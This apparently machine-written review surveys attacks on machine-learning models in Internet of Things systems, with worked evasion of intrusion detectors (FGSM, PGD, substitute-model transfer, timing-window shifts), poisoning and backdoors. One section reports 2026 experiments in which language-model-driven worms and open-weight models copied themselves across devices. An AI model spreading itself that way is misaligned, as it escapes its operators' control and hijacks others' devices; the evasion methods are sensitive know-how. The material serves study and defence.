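# Attacks on machine-learning models in Internet of Things systems

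## Where machine-learning models sit in connected-device systems

The Internet of Things (IoT) consists of physical devices with sensors or actuators that exchange data over a network, such as doorbell cameras, fitness bands, electricity meters and vibration sensors on factory motors. Many IoT systems use machine-learning models, programs whose behaviour comes from example data instead of hand-written rules, to recognise objects and speech, predict faults and detect network intruders. An attacker may craft an input that the model gets wrong, copy the model, learn about its training data, corrupt its training, or drain the battery of the device it runs on. How hard each attack is depends largely on where the model runs and who can access it.

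*Foundational Cybersecurity Activities for IoT Product Manufacturers* (Fagan, Megas and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an IoT device as something with at least one sensor or actuator and at least one network interface, such as Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. The product a customer buys often includes more than the device, such as a phone app, a separate box that links the device to the internet, or servers run by the manufacturer. A model can sit in any of these.

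Transforma Insights' *Global IoT connections will grow from 21 billion in 2025* (2026) estimates that there were 21 billion active devices at the end of 2025, almost 60% of them consumer products. Ericsson's *IoT connections outlook* and IoT Analytics give similar figures for that year, 22.3 billion connections and 21.1 billion devices respectively. Earlier forecasts were much higher. *Orchestrating the Development Lifecycle of Machine Learning-Based IoT Applications* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2019) repeated a prediction of about 75 billion devices by 2025, and *Unraveling Attacks in Machine Learning-based IoT Ecosystems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) repeated one of 80 billion. Papers that use those forecasts to motivate an attack overstate the number of devices almost fourfold.

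### From sensor to cloud

A vibration sensor bolted to a pump turns movement into a voltage, and a converter turns the voltage into numbers. A microcontroller (a small, cheap computer on a single chip) collects a second or so of these numbers into a window and sends it by short-range radio to a gateway, the local computer that connects a group of devices to the wider network. The gateway forwards the data to the cloud (servers in a data centre), where software stores it and compares it with the history of this pump and others. The cloud then sends back a response, such as a maintenance order or a command that stops the pump.

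A fault-prediction model could run at any of those stops. *Zero-Trust Foundation Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) mentions a commercial version for railways, in which KONUX monitors track infrastructure in real time. Electricity suppliers similarly forecast load from smart meters, and Liu and colleagues describe a project that used meter data to predict whether a technician's visit was necessary. In a wearable, an activity-recognition model labels each window of data from a wrist motion sensor as walking, running or a fall. Cameras feed models that recognise objects and people.

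A spoken request often passes through several computers before a system acts on it. In an example from Qian and colleagues, a car's computer processes the request and sends it to the cloud, where a routing system that also uses road cameras picks the route. The car then converts the answer to speech. The passenger experiences one service, but it involves at least two models on two computers with different owners.

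A second family of models takes network traffic as input. Device-identification software collects the traffic a device produces, extracts features that act as a fingerprint, and uses a trained classifier to name the type of device. An intrusion detector classifies traffic as benign or as an attack, a task that Liu and colleagues describe as technically very similar to device identification. Some detectors learn from labelled examples of attacks, while others build a profile of normal behaviour and flag departures from it. One such departure, in an example from Li and colleagues, would be a thermostat that starts to send large volumes of encrypted data at odd hours. Malware detectors classify program files, and Liu and colleagues note two difficulties peculiar to IoT. Malicious code may target any of several processor architectures, which makes detectors built for ordinary computers hard to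 reuse, and the devices have little memory or power to spare for the detector.

### A small intrusion detector

Most of the vocabulary of the field fits into one example. Suppose a gateway runs a detector that examines each flow, meaning the series of packets that make up one exchange between two machines. It uses three features, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1: packet count x₁, mean packet size x₂ and flow duration x₃. It computes a score

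z = 4x₁ + 2x₂ − 3x₃ − 1

and turns the score into an attack probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The detector raises an alert when p is at least 0.5, or equivalently when z is at least 0. This method is logistic regression, which Qian and colleagues rank among the simplest classifiers in use.

A malicious flow with the features (0.8, 0.4, 0.3), a short burst of many packets, scores 3.2 + 0.8 − 0.9 − 1 = 2.1. This gives p = 0.89 and triggers an alert. A benign flow with the features (0.2, 0.5, 0.6), which has fewer packets spread over a longer time, scores −1.0. This gives p = 0.27, so the flow passes.

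The model's parameters are 4, 2, −3 and −1. The first three are weights, one for each feature, and the last is a constant called the bias. Aouedi, Vu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Intelligent Internet of Things*, write any predictive model as y = f(x; θ), where x is the input, y is the prediction and θ is all the parameters. One layer of a neural network has the form σ(Wx + b), where W is a table of weights, b is the biases and σ is a non-linear function. The small detector is a single unit of such a layer, so what is true of it tends to be true of a camera model with a million parameters, although the larger model does more arithmetic.

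Training sets the model's parameters from data, and inference applies the trained model to new inputs. Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. For a classifier like this one, the usual loss is −ln p when the flow is an attack and −ln(1 − p) when it is benign. The malicious flow above has a loss of 0.12. If the detector had given it a p of 0.27, the loss would have been 1.31.

The gradient lists how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes. For logistic regression, the gradient for each weight is (p − y) times the matching feature, and for the bias it is p − y, where y is 1 for an attack and 0 otherwise. On the malicious flow, p − y is −0.109, so the gradient is (−0.087, −0.044, −0.033) for the weights and −0.109 for the bias. These values are all negative, so raising the parameters lowers the loss. A training step moves every parameter a little way against its gradient.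 With a step size of 1, the weights become 4.087, 2.044 and −2.967, the bias becomes −0.891, and p for this flow rises from 0.89 to 0.91. Training repeats such steps over many flows until the loss stops falling.

The same calculus also gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, with the parameters held fixed. This gradient is (p − y) times the weights, here (−0.44, −0.22, 0.33). It has little use in ordinary training but is central to evasion, which means changing an input at inference time so that the model misclassifies it.

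The value p is the model's confidence score. It can be read as a probability only if the traffic on the network resembles the training data. The cut-off of 0.5 is the decision threshold, which the detector's operator can change. At a threshold of 0.9, the detector would not flag the malicious flow, which scored 0.89.

Two rates describe the effect of a detector's threshold. The true positive rate is the share of attacks that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of benign flows that it flags. Raising the threshold never increases either rate. Suppose a gateway handles 100,000 flows in a day, 100 of them malicious, and its detector has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. The detector catches 95 attacks and raises 999 false alarms, so more than nine in ten alerts are wrong even though both rates seem good.

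### Where the computation runs

In cloud inference, the device sends its reading x to a server, which computes f(x; θ) and returns the result. The parameters stay in the data centre, and the model can be as large as the operator will pay for. However, the distance between device and server causes delay, according to Liu and colleagues, and raw sound, images or measurements leave the building. Operators can shorten the distance by placing a server nearby, which is known as edge computing, but a smaller machine may require a less precise model.

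On-device inference keeps both the sensor reading and the model's parameters on the device. The hardware is very limited. *Quantized Neural Networks for Microcontrollers* (Abushahla, Varam and colleagues, 2025) describes typical microcontrollers as having a few hundred kilobytes of on-chip memory, clock speeds of 40 to 400 MHz and power budgets in milliwatts, and as running systems that often take up only 64 to 256 kB.

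A microcontroller can run out of working memory before it runs out of storage. *Evaluating the Energy Efficiency of NPU-Accelerated Machine Learning Inference on Embedded Microcontrollers* (2025) lists how much of each several models need. A classifier of handwritten digits occupies about 22 kB of storage and needs 17 kB of working memory for its intermediate results. FD-MobileNet, an image model, occupies only 200 kB of storage but needs about 1 MB of working memory. That is roughly eight times the working memory of the STM32L475, a microcontroller that *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* (2025) gives as an example. The largest model listed, the object detector TinyYolo, takes up 9.7 MB. Because working memory is limited, *Power-Performance Characterization of TinyML Systems* (2026) recommends choosing a network whose largest layer fits into on-chip memory. Running time also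 matters. Among three versions of one network in that study, the largest took almost six times as long to run as the smallest.

To make models fit, engineers usually quantize them, storing each parameter as a small integer instead of a 32-bit decimal number, with one scale factor shared by all the parameters. With 8-bit integers, the parameters take a quarter of the space, and Abushahla and colleagues cite energy savings of about 20 times for each multiplication. In the example detector, a scale of 4/127 turns the parameters 4, 2, −3 and −1 into the integers 127, 64, −95 and −32, and the malicious flow still scores 2.10. In a deep network, the rounding errors can add up, so the quantized model on a device computes a slightly different function from the original on the developer's server, and the two may classify an input near the decision boundary differently.

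Energy is the other limit. *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* cites benchmark models that use between 0.1 and 10 millijoules per inference. A common coin cell holds about 2,400 joules. If a device did nothing but run one inference per second, the cell would last around nine months at 0.1 millijoules per inference and less than three days at 10. A battery-powered device therefore has to sleep most of the time, and anything that keeps it awake shortens its battery life.

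Split inference divides a neural network between a device and a server. The device runs the first layers on an input x and sends the intermediate values, h = f₁(x; θ₁), to the server, which runs the remaining layers to compute y = f₂(h; θ₂). This spares the device most of the arithmetic and avoids sending the raw image or recording to the server. How much privacy this protects is uncertain, because h is computed from x and may retain much of its information. Liu and colleagues call this collaborative inference and report that researchers have built attacks on it for industrial systems. The term is easily confused with collaborative learning, another name for federated learning.

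Federated learning is a way of training a model, and a manufacturer can combine it with any way of running the finished model. The server sends the current parameters to many devices. Each device takes some training steps on its own data and returns the changed parameters, or just the difference. The server combines the results, usually as an average weighted by the amount of data on each device, and starts another round. If one gateway trained on 300 flows and returned a weight of 4.2 for packet count, and another trained on 100 flows and returned 3.8, the new shared weight is (300 × 4.2 + 100 × 3.8) / 400 = 4.1. The flows stay on the gateways, so the server cannot inspect them, and an attacker who controls a device can make it return any values.

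### What differs from a model on a server

A company that runs a model only on its own servers can log queries, block suspicious accounts and replace the model the same day. Cloud inference for IoT keeps most of these advantages. The other arrangements lose some of them, and the devices themselves have further weaknesses.

Li and colleagues describe IoT devices as often physically exposed. Anyone can buy a smart lock or unscrew a camera from a wall. If the device runs a machine-learning model, that person can try to read its memory or measure its power use, timing and electromagnetic emissions while the model runs. Physical traces of computation that reveal information are called side channels, and Liu and colleagues describe how they can be used to recover a model's structure and parameters. Someone who can only query a model on a distant server can measure much less.

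Devices also stay in place for a long time with little attention. Fagan and colleagues write that manufacturers and customers frequently expect IoT products to serve for decades, often under strict cost limits, and that many products lack security functions their customers could use. The average working life is probably much shorter, since Transforma Insights reports sales of 5 billion units in 2025 against a stock of 21 billion, which suggests about five years. But the long-lived devices tend to be in meters, buildings and factories, and a manufacturer that earned a few dollars on a sensor has little reason to keep retraining its model. A detector installed in 2026 and left unchanged until 2040 would face fourteen years of attack traffic that its training data did not contain.

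A camera model processes whatever passes in front of the lens, and a voice assistant processes any sound in the room, including sound from a television. Server-side models such as spam filters also take input from strangers, but their operators can usually require an account or limit the number of requests, whereas people can walk past a camera without logging in.

Finally, a product line may consist of thousands or millions of units with the same hardware, software and model parameters. An attacker can buy one unit, experiment on it in private, and then use the result on all the others. The Mirai botnet, a network of hijacked IoT devices that disrupted internet services along the US East Coast in 2016 by flooding them with traffic, exploited a similar uniformity. It spread by trying a short list of factory-set passwords, not by attacking machine-learning models. Because units of a product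 shipped with the same password, each password on the list gave access to many devices. Shared model parameters could be a similar weakness, though only within a product line. Devices from different manufacturers vary widely, and an input that fools one company's camera may not fool another's.

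## Attackers, targets and security properties

A burglar may want a doorbell camera to miss a face, while a rival manufacturer may want a copy of the camera's model. These attackers need different access and cause different harm, and a defence against one may do nothing against the other. Security researchers therefore describe an attacker by goal, knowledge, capability and strategy. Liu and colleagues trace this adversary model to papers by Barreno and colleagues in 2010 and Biggio and colleagues in 2013, and write that it is now widely accepted as the standard.

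### The adversary model

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, sorted attacks on classifiers into eight classes by whether the attacker can influence the training data or only send inputs to the finished model, whether the attack lets hostile inputs through or blocks benign ones, and whether it concerns one particular input or a broad range. In one of their examples, a spammer first sends harmless messages made of the words of a planned sales pitch in a different order. A filter that looks only at single words and retrains on incoming mail learns to treat those words as harmless and later lets the pitch through. An intruder could try the same on a gateway whose detector retrains on recent traffic.

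In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2018) split the attacker's knowledge into four parts: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. A white-box attacker knows all four. A gray-box attacker typically knows the features and the kind of algorithm, collects similar data elsewhere, and uses it to train a substitute for the real model. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, but Biggio and Roli doubt that anyone attacks with no knowledge at all. Someone attacking a camera, for example, knows that its inputs are pixels and can guess that its training data included pictures of the things it recognises.

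Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but defenders still test against white-box attacks to estimate the worst-case damage. That estimate may be too low, because a cleverer attack than the one they try may do more.

Capability covers which data the attacker can change and within what limits. Altered malware, for instance, still has to run. Strategy then becomes an optimisation problem. For a single input x, the attacker looks for

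x* = argmax A(x′; k), over all x′ in Φ(x),

where Φ(x) is the set of versions of x that the attacker can actually produce, k is what the attacker knows, and A measures how well a version serves the goal.

The small intrusion detector described earlier, with the score z = 4x₁ + 2x₂ − 3x₃ − 1, shows why the limits matter. It flags a malicious flow with packet count 0.8, mean packet size 0.4 and duration 0.3, because z is 2.1. An attacker who knows the parameters could lower z to −1.1 by setting the packet count to zero, but a flow with no packets can't carry out the attack. The flow has to carry the same amount of data, so packet count times packet size must stay at 0.32. Sending half as many packets, each twice as large, lowers z to 1.3. If the attacker also stretches the duration to 0.8, z drops to −0.2 and the detector raises no alert.

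### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

A model has confidentiality if information about its parameters, design and training data stays with the people entitled to it. It has integrity if attackers cannot make it give wrong outputs that suit them. It has availability if its users can get outputs reliably and on time. These definitions roughly follow *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The taxonomy uses "privacy" where most security specialists would use "confidentiality", because researchers in this field use "privacy" for leaks about the model as well as leaks about people.

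Barreno and colleagues used narrower definitions. An integrity attack produces false negatives (hostile inputs that pass), and an availability attack usually produces false positives (benign inputs that the system blocks). These definitions work for a spam filter or an intrusion detector, but not for a traffic camera that misclassifies a bus as a lorry, since neither answer is "hostile". They would also make any false-alarm attack on a detector an availability attack. Under the NIST definitions, the same attack might be an integrity attack, because the detector gives the wrong output that the attacker chose, or an availability attack, if the alarms make the detector useless. Counts of "integrity attacks" from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

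Three further distinctions recur in the literature:

- A targeted attack concerns chosen inputs or a chosen victim, such as one intruder whom a door camera should accept. An indiscriminate attack makes the model fail broadly. Some papers instead call an attack targeted when the attacker picks the wrong answer, and Biggio and Roli warn that this causes confusion.
- A passive attacker observes and collects information, while an active attacker disrupts or changes something. Querying a model to copy it is an awkward case. It leaves the model unchanged, but the attacker has to send inputs, which the operator can log.
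- Training-time attacks corrupt what the model learns, and inference-time attacks act on the finished model. Backdoors need both. The attacker plants the behaviour during training and later has to present the trigger.

### Six positions in an IoT system

An attacker's capability depends mostly on where the attacker stands.

An attacker in front of the sensor can change the scene or the sound, but cannot edit the digital file that the model receives. Viewing distance, angle, lighting and the camera's limits distort the change before it reaches the model. The attacker usually sees only how the device responds, such as whether a door unlocks.

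A sender of network traffic chooses the content, size and timing of packets, although Barreno and colleagues point out that routers may alter packets or change their timing and order. The sender can read replies and may notice when the gateway cuts a connection. The sender's strength as an attacker also depends heavily on what else they know. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) compares an eavesdropper who sees only network traffic with an insider who has the detector's model. The insider is strictly stronger against the same system.

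An attacker who controls a compromised device can read its sensor data and any model stored on it. The attacker can also falsify readings, send traffic from inside the network and, in federated learning, return false updates. One compromised device can thus give the attacker four of the six capabilities that Vassilev and colleagues list: control of training data, inference inputs and model updates, as well as query access.

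A paying user of a prediction service can submit any input and see the prediction, sometimes with a confidence score, but cannot access the model's parameters, the training data or other customers' inputs. This limited access can still be enough for an evasion attack. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box evasion methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

An attacker with physical access to a device can try to read its memory, measure side channels and change what it stores. *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (2020) includes tampering with a model's storage among the attacks on machine learning, and treats physical access as a strong assumption. That is reasonable for a server in a locked building, but an attacker can get physical access to a consumer camera by buying one. A purchased unit is more useful for extracting information than for tampering,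 because what the attacker learns may apply to the whole product line, whereas tampering affects only that unit.

A supplier of data, models or updates can change a model's behaviour before the customer unpacks the device. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* describes an adversary who can alter the learning procedure as very powerful and hard to defend against. The operator of a federated-learning server can also be this kind of attacker. Liu and colleagues describe an attack in which the operator follows the protocol exactly and still learns where training records came from.

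### How attackers gain a compromised device

Attackers have never needed AI to hijack home devices, as the Mirai botnet showed. In Vennavally-Rao (2026), *Hackers’ new weapon could soon hide in your smart home*, Nicolas Papernot, a computer engineering professor at the University of Toronto, explains that people used to regard these devices as low-value targets, so most have poor security and are easy to hijack. He expects attackers to use them to reach more sensitive machines, or for their computing power.

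Two experiments in 2026 suggest that AI could make hijacking easier. In one, published in June, Papernot's team studied a worm (malware that copies itself between machines) driven by a language model that anyone can download. Older worms such as WannaCry exploited a single flaw, and a patch for that flaw stopped them. The new worm looks for whatever weakness each machine has. According to Live Science, it spread over a week to about 62% of the 33 machines in a simulated corporate network that included IoT devices. CleverHans, the team's research site, describes the network as isolated and its weaknesses as common in corporate networks.

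In October, Zhou and Freeman (2026), of the AI company Anthropic, warned in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be months away from copying themselves across cheap IoT devices. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, describes how the company's researchers split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. No single box had enough memory to hold the whole model, but together they ran it slowly.

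A separate test used eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. A larger open-weight model, GLM-5.2, spread to all eight in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer completed many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to catch up with GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate.

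Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the researchers had told the models to spread and had left the target machines without any login. His objection about the login is a good one, because without one the October test provides almost no evidence of how easily a model can break in. The June worm did have to break in, though into a simulated office rather than a home.

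The experiments do not show that such worms are spreading among household devices. They do suggest that the number of compromised devices may grow, and that attacks that start from a compromised device deserve more weight than they get in older threat models. Neither worm attacked the machine-learning models already in these devices, but a similar worm could give an attacker the access needed to do so.

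### The attack families

The table gives the usual requirements for each family of attack. Individual attacks often need less, or more.

| Attack family | Position needed | Knowledge needed | Target | Property harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | In front of the sensor, sender of traffic, or compromised device | Black-box is often enough; white-box is more efficient | The model's output on an altered input | Integrity |
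| Energy and delay attacks | Anyone who can send inputs | Black-box | The device or server that runs the model | Availability |
| Model extraction | Paying user or holder of the device | Outputs, or side-channel measurements | Parameters, structure or behaviour of the model | Confidentiality |
| Membership inference | Paying user, or participant in training | The record in question and the model's outputs | Presence of a record in the training data | Confidentiality |
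| Reconstruction | Paying user, or server that receives gradients or intermediate values | Outputs, gradients or intermediate values | Training data or private inputs | Confidentiality |
| Property inference | Paying user, or participant in training | Outputs or updates, and usually similar data | Facts about the training data as a whole | Confidentiality |
| Poisoning | Compromised device or supplier | Some idea of the training data and algorithm | Training data or model updates | Integrity or availability, sometimes confidentiality |
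| Backdoor | Compromised device or supplier, plus a way to present the trigger | The trigger and a way into training | Behaviour on inputs that contain the trigger | Mostly integrity |

Liu and colleagues sort the literature on IoT into six families of attack. Four target confidentiality: membership inference, reconstruction, property inference and model extraction. The other two are poisoning and evasion, which they call adversarial attacks. Vassilev and colleagues group attacks by the security property they harm, so the four confidentiality families share one heading. They also split poisoning into several entries, according to whether the attacker corrupts data or the model itself, controls the labels, or plants a trigger.

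The NIST scheme also includes a category for attacks that increase a model's energy use or delay. Liu and colleagues have no such category, although they mention flooding a smart home with commands as an availability attack. This is a serious gap in a survey of devices that often run on batteries. Their survey covers physical access better because it includes model extraction through side channels, while Vassilev and colleagues leave conventional attacks on the underlying platform to other taxonomies.

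*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev and colleagues, NIST, 2025) also classifies attacks on generative AI (models that produce text or images) separately from attacks on the predictive models that most IoT products use. A voice assistant built on a language model would fall under both. Since June 2025, the report's web page has carried a notice of an error on the page where the index of attacks begins. The notice does not identify the error, so the explanations in the main text are a safer guide than the index alone.

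### Where the three properties fit badly

Model extraction harms confidentiality, which may be the main loss for a company that sells access to its model. But many attackers use the copy to prepare other attacks. An attacker with a copied roadside camera model can test altered inputs in private, with full knowledge of the copy, and then try the successful ones on the real camera. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) describes this two-stage approach as a way to gain white-box knowledge, and notes that white-box attacks are sometimes an order of magnitude more efficient. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers trained an imitation of Proofpoint's email protection system and used what they learned to evade the original. Extraction is therefore more than a minor risk for a model that controls entry through a door, even if the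 manufacturer does not mind competitors seeing the model.

Poisoning is hard to assign to a single security property because the same access can serve different goals. An attacker who controls some of the gateways that supply training data for a shared intrusion detector could mislabel flows to make the detector so inaccurate that its operator switches it off, which harms availability. The attacker could instead plant a backdoor that makes the detector ignore one kind of malicious flow and otherwise work normally, which harms integrity. For generative models, Vassilev and colleagues list backdoor poisoning under privacy as well.

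The definitions also overlap. Liu and colleagues count inaccurate output among the effects of availability attacks, so poisoning a fault predictor to make it miss failing pumps could count as an attack on either integrity or availability. This classification matters less than what the attacker can do next, particularly when attackers chain several attacks.

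## Evasion of traffic and malware detectors

An intruder can get past a gateway's detector by changing malicious traffic until the model labels it benign, and malware authors can do the same with program files. This is harder than fooling an image classifier, because the altered traffic or program still has to work. Experiments without this requirement tend to overstate how often evasion would succeed.

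### Evasion as an optimisation problem

Take an input x with the correct label y. The attacker looks for a small change δ that makes the model as wrong as possible:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every feature i.

Here L is the loss and θ the parameters, as in training, and ε is the perturbation budget, the most that any one feature may change.

Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, use two standard methods to solve this problem. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step:

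x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

The term ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every feature moves by ε in the direction that raises the loss.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))).

Here t is the step number and α is the step size. The projection Π keeps every feature within ε of its original value. PGD recomputes the gradient at every step, so it can follow a curved decision boundary that one large step would miss.

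The example detector computes z = 4x₁ + 2x₂ − 3x₃ − 1 from packet count, mean packet size and duration, and gives the malicious flow (0.8, 0.4, 0.3) a z of 2.1. FGSM moves each feature by ε against the sign of its weight, so it lowers the first two and raises the third. With ε = 0.25, the flow becomes (0.55, 0.15, 0.55), z falls to −0.15, and the detector raises no alert. Each unit of ε lowers z by 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, so any ε above 2.1/9, or about 0.23, is enough to evade detection. PGD would end at the same point because the gradient of a linear score never changes direction.

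### Changing numbers and changing traffic

The altered flow is still only a list of numbers, and the attacker has to send traffic that produces them. Multiplying packet count by packet size now gives 0.08, down from 0.32, so the flow carries about a quarter of its original data. If the attack needs all of that data, the evasion has failed even though the detector raises no alarm.

If the attacker can change only the duration, by pausing between packets, even the maximum duration of 1.0 gives z = 3.2 + 0.8 − 3 − 1 = 0, which still triggers an alert. The attacker described earlier, who reshaped the flow without losing any data, got past the detector but needed changes of up to 0.5 per feature, about twice what FGSM needed.

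A feature-space attack directly edits the numerical features that a detector uses. A realisable attack changes the traffic or program itself, which changes the features indirectly. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi, 2026) summarises Pierazzi and colleagues' conditions for realisable attacks: the attacker must have a way to make the change, the altered traffic or program must still work as intended, the change must survive the detector's preprocessing, and the result must look plausible. Changing real traffic or a real program also tends to alter features that the attacker wanted to keep the same.

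Whether an attacker can evade a network traffic detector depends largely on who controls each feature. *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues, 2026) sorts 13 common features this way. An attacker can set a flow's duration and its number of outgoing packets and bytes. Other features, such as the total packet count and the packet rate, follow from these. The number of incoming packets and bytes depends on the victim. The paper also treats the protocol and both port numbers as fixed, which is cautious because a sender can usually choose its own source port.

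### Evasion through a substitute network

An attacker outside the network cannot compute gradients on an unseen detector, but can train a substitute model and craft adversarial examples against it. The attacker then relies on transferability, the tendency of such examples to fool other models too. Transfer often works because models trained on similar data tend to learn similar boundaries between classes, but it can fail. Other attackers create the substitute by querying the real detector to copy its behavior.

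Debicha and colleagues call their version Distance to Target Center (D2TC). The attacker collects public information about the target network, builds a similar network from equipment on the market, records its traffic, and trains a substitute detector on the recordings. The attacker does all the trial and error on this substitute.

To disguise a malicious flow x₀, the attacker computes M, the average of the benign flows, and moves the flow towards it. In round t, each chosen feature f becomes

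xₜ(f) = Project[x₀(f) + c · t · ‖M − x₀‖ · sign(M(f) − x₀(f))].

The term ‖M − x₀‖ is the straight-line distance between the flow and the benign average, and c is a small constant that controls the step size. Project replaces an impossible value, such as a negative duration, with the nearest possible one, and is also meant to keep related features consistent. The attacker can change only duration, packets sent and bytes sent. In each round, the attacker tries changing them alone, in pairs and all together, stopping as soon as the substitute outputs "benign" or after ten rounds without success.

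The same search works on the example detector. Suppose the benign average is (0.2, 0.5, 0.6) and c is 0.1. The distance is 0.68, so the changes grow by 0.068 per round. Changing duration and packet count together gives (0.46, 0.4, 0.64) and a z of −0.27 in round five, while changing duration alone would still leave z at 0.07 in round ten. The flow from round five carries only 58% of the original data. If the attack must deliver all of it, Project would have to correct the flow, and the search might need to continue.

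The attacker then sends the successful flows to the real network. Debicha and colleagues tested how well such flows transfer, using two public datasets of IoT traffic, ToN-IoT and BoT-IoT. They split each dataset evenly between defender and attacker, giving each side more than 40,000 records from ToN-IoT and more than 24,000 from BoT-IoT. Both sides trained a k-nearest neighbours classifier, which compares a flow with similar past flows, and three kinds of classifier based on decision trees. All scored above 90% on unaltered traffic.

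For distributed denial-of-service attacks (floods from many machines at once), the detection rate of XGBoost, a method that adds up many small decision trees, fell from 100% to 14% on BoT-IoT and from 96% to 38% on ToN-IoT. Detection of backdoor traffic fell from over 90% to under 10% for every classifier. The changes to the traffic were small. On ToN-IoT, the average change in duration ranged from 0.10 to 1.05 seconds, depending on the attack. Averaged over the four substitutes, the defender's detection rate was 49% for nearest neighbours, 52% for a single decision tree, 53% for a random forest (a vote among many trees) and 64% for XGBoost.

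A random forest was the most effective substitute model against all four classifiers, so the attacker did not need to know which one the defender used. XGBoost detected 63% of flows crafted using another XGBoost model but only 53% of those crafted using a random forest.

These rates probably overstate how well the attack would work in practice. The attacker's half of the data came from the same laboratory network as the defender's, so the experiment skipped the hardest part of the attack, building a replica that resembles an unfamiliar factory or home. Debicha and colleagues also altered flow records and do not report sending the altered traffic to a live target to check that the attacks still worked.

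### Which classifiers withstand small changes

Raj and colleagues compared a random forest and two neural networks as classifiers on ACI-IoT-2023, a dataset of about 1.2 million flows. One network was an LSTM, which is designed for sequences, although it received each flow as a single step. They call the other a convolutional network, but it consists of six fully connected layers. The attacker had white-box access to both networks. A random forest has no usable gradient, so Raj and colleagues attacked it with examples crafted against the fully connected network.

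| Attack | Fully connected network | LSTM | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 99.4% | 99.98% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.01 | 95.5% | 85.0% | 26.8% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 49.5% | 51.3% | 26.6% |
| PGD, ε = 0.01 | 85.4% | 68.6% | 26.9% |
| PGD, ε = 0.1 | 28.7% | 29.6% | 28.0% |

The table shows accuracy over all classes. The forest was the best model on clean data but lost most of its accuracy under the smallest change, even though the attack was not designed for it. Its 26.8% accuracy is about what a model would score by calling every flow benign, since benign flows make up 26.9% of the test set. Raj and colleagues attribute this to the thresholds in decision trees, where a slight change can send a flow down a different branch. They recommend the fully connected network for real deployments.

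That recommendation goes further than the experiment supports. The feature-space attacks changed all 30 features independently, including the flow's identifier and timestamp. A forest could score almost perfectly by learning when each attack ran in the recording, and a slight shift in the timestamps would then ruin its accuracy. If so, the collapse reflects the dataset more than a weakness of forests. Accuracy is also a poor measure of evasion because it falls when the model mistakes one attack for another, which would still raise an alert, and when it wrongly flags benign traffic.

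### Moving packets between time windows

Many industrial detectors cut time into windows, compute statistics for the packets in each window, and classify those statistics. In October 2026, Ennaji and colleagues published an attack that exploits the boundaries between windows. A packet sent slightly earlier or later falls into the neighbouring window and changes the statistics of both. They call the resulting false picture a phantom state.

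Their test detectors use windows of 2 seconds and five features: packet count, total bytes, duration, and the mean and standard deviation of the gaps between packets. For each packet in the malicious flow, the attacker works out the shift needed to cross the nearest boundary, and makes it only if it is no larger than

β = min(σ, Δmax).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the gaps between packets in the attacker's own flow, and Δmax is a cap of between 0.1 and 1 second. Suppose σ is 0.3 seconds, the cap is 0.25 seconds and a window ends at 4 seconds. The attacker can move a packet due at 3.9 seconds into the next window by delaying it just over 0.1 seconds. A packet due at 3.5 seconds would need a delay of half a second, which is too long, so it stays in its current window.

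The attacker must control when the packets are sent and know roughly how long the window is, but doesn't need to query the detector or record benign traffic. An earlier timing attack, TANTRA, evaded three detectors 99.99% of the time on average, according to Ennaji and colleagues, but the attacker first had to record benign traffic on the target network and train a model to imitate its timing.

Ennaji and colleagues tested 14 categories of attack from ToN-IoT and a 2025 industrial dataset called DataSense. They defined the success rate as the share of previously detected windows that the detector no longer flagged. With a cap of 1 second, the success rate against distributed denial-of-service traffic in DataSense was 96% for a neural network, 87% for a random forest and 85% for XGBoost. For four ToN-IoT categories, including denial of service and scanning, the success rate was under 1.5%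 for every model.

The attack traffic explains much of this gap. The DataSense denial-of-service attacks hold connections open by sending packets slowly, so each flow spans many windows with few packets in each. Shifting those packets can leave a window empty. An empty window produces no record to classify, and the main success rates count it as evaded, even though its packets have only moved to an adjacent window, where the detector may still flag them.

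The attack also becomes easier to spot as it grows stronger. On ToN-IoT backdoor traffic, a monitor that compared actual with expected packet times missed 92% of altered traffic when changes were capped at 0.1 seconds, but only 34% when the cap was 1 second. Another attack, which repeatedly queried the detector, succeeded more often on the same traffic but needed 29,120 queries. It needed 328,870 queries on denial-of-service floods from many machines, and an operator with basic logging should notice that many.

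These results are a reason to doubt the advice against tree-based classifiers. On ToN-IoT ransomware traffic, the phantom-state attack succeeded 41% of the time against the neural network and only 6% of the time against the forest and XGBoost. Ennaji and colleagues caution that the neural network was also weaker on clean traffic, which may account for part of the difference. Still, when the attacker could change only timing, the forest held up better than the neural network in most categories, the reverse of what Raj and colleagues found. Anyone choosing a classifier should test it against changes that a sender can actually make.

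### Evasion of malware detectors

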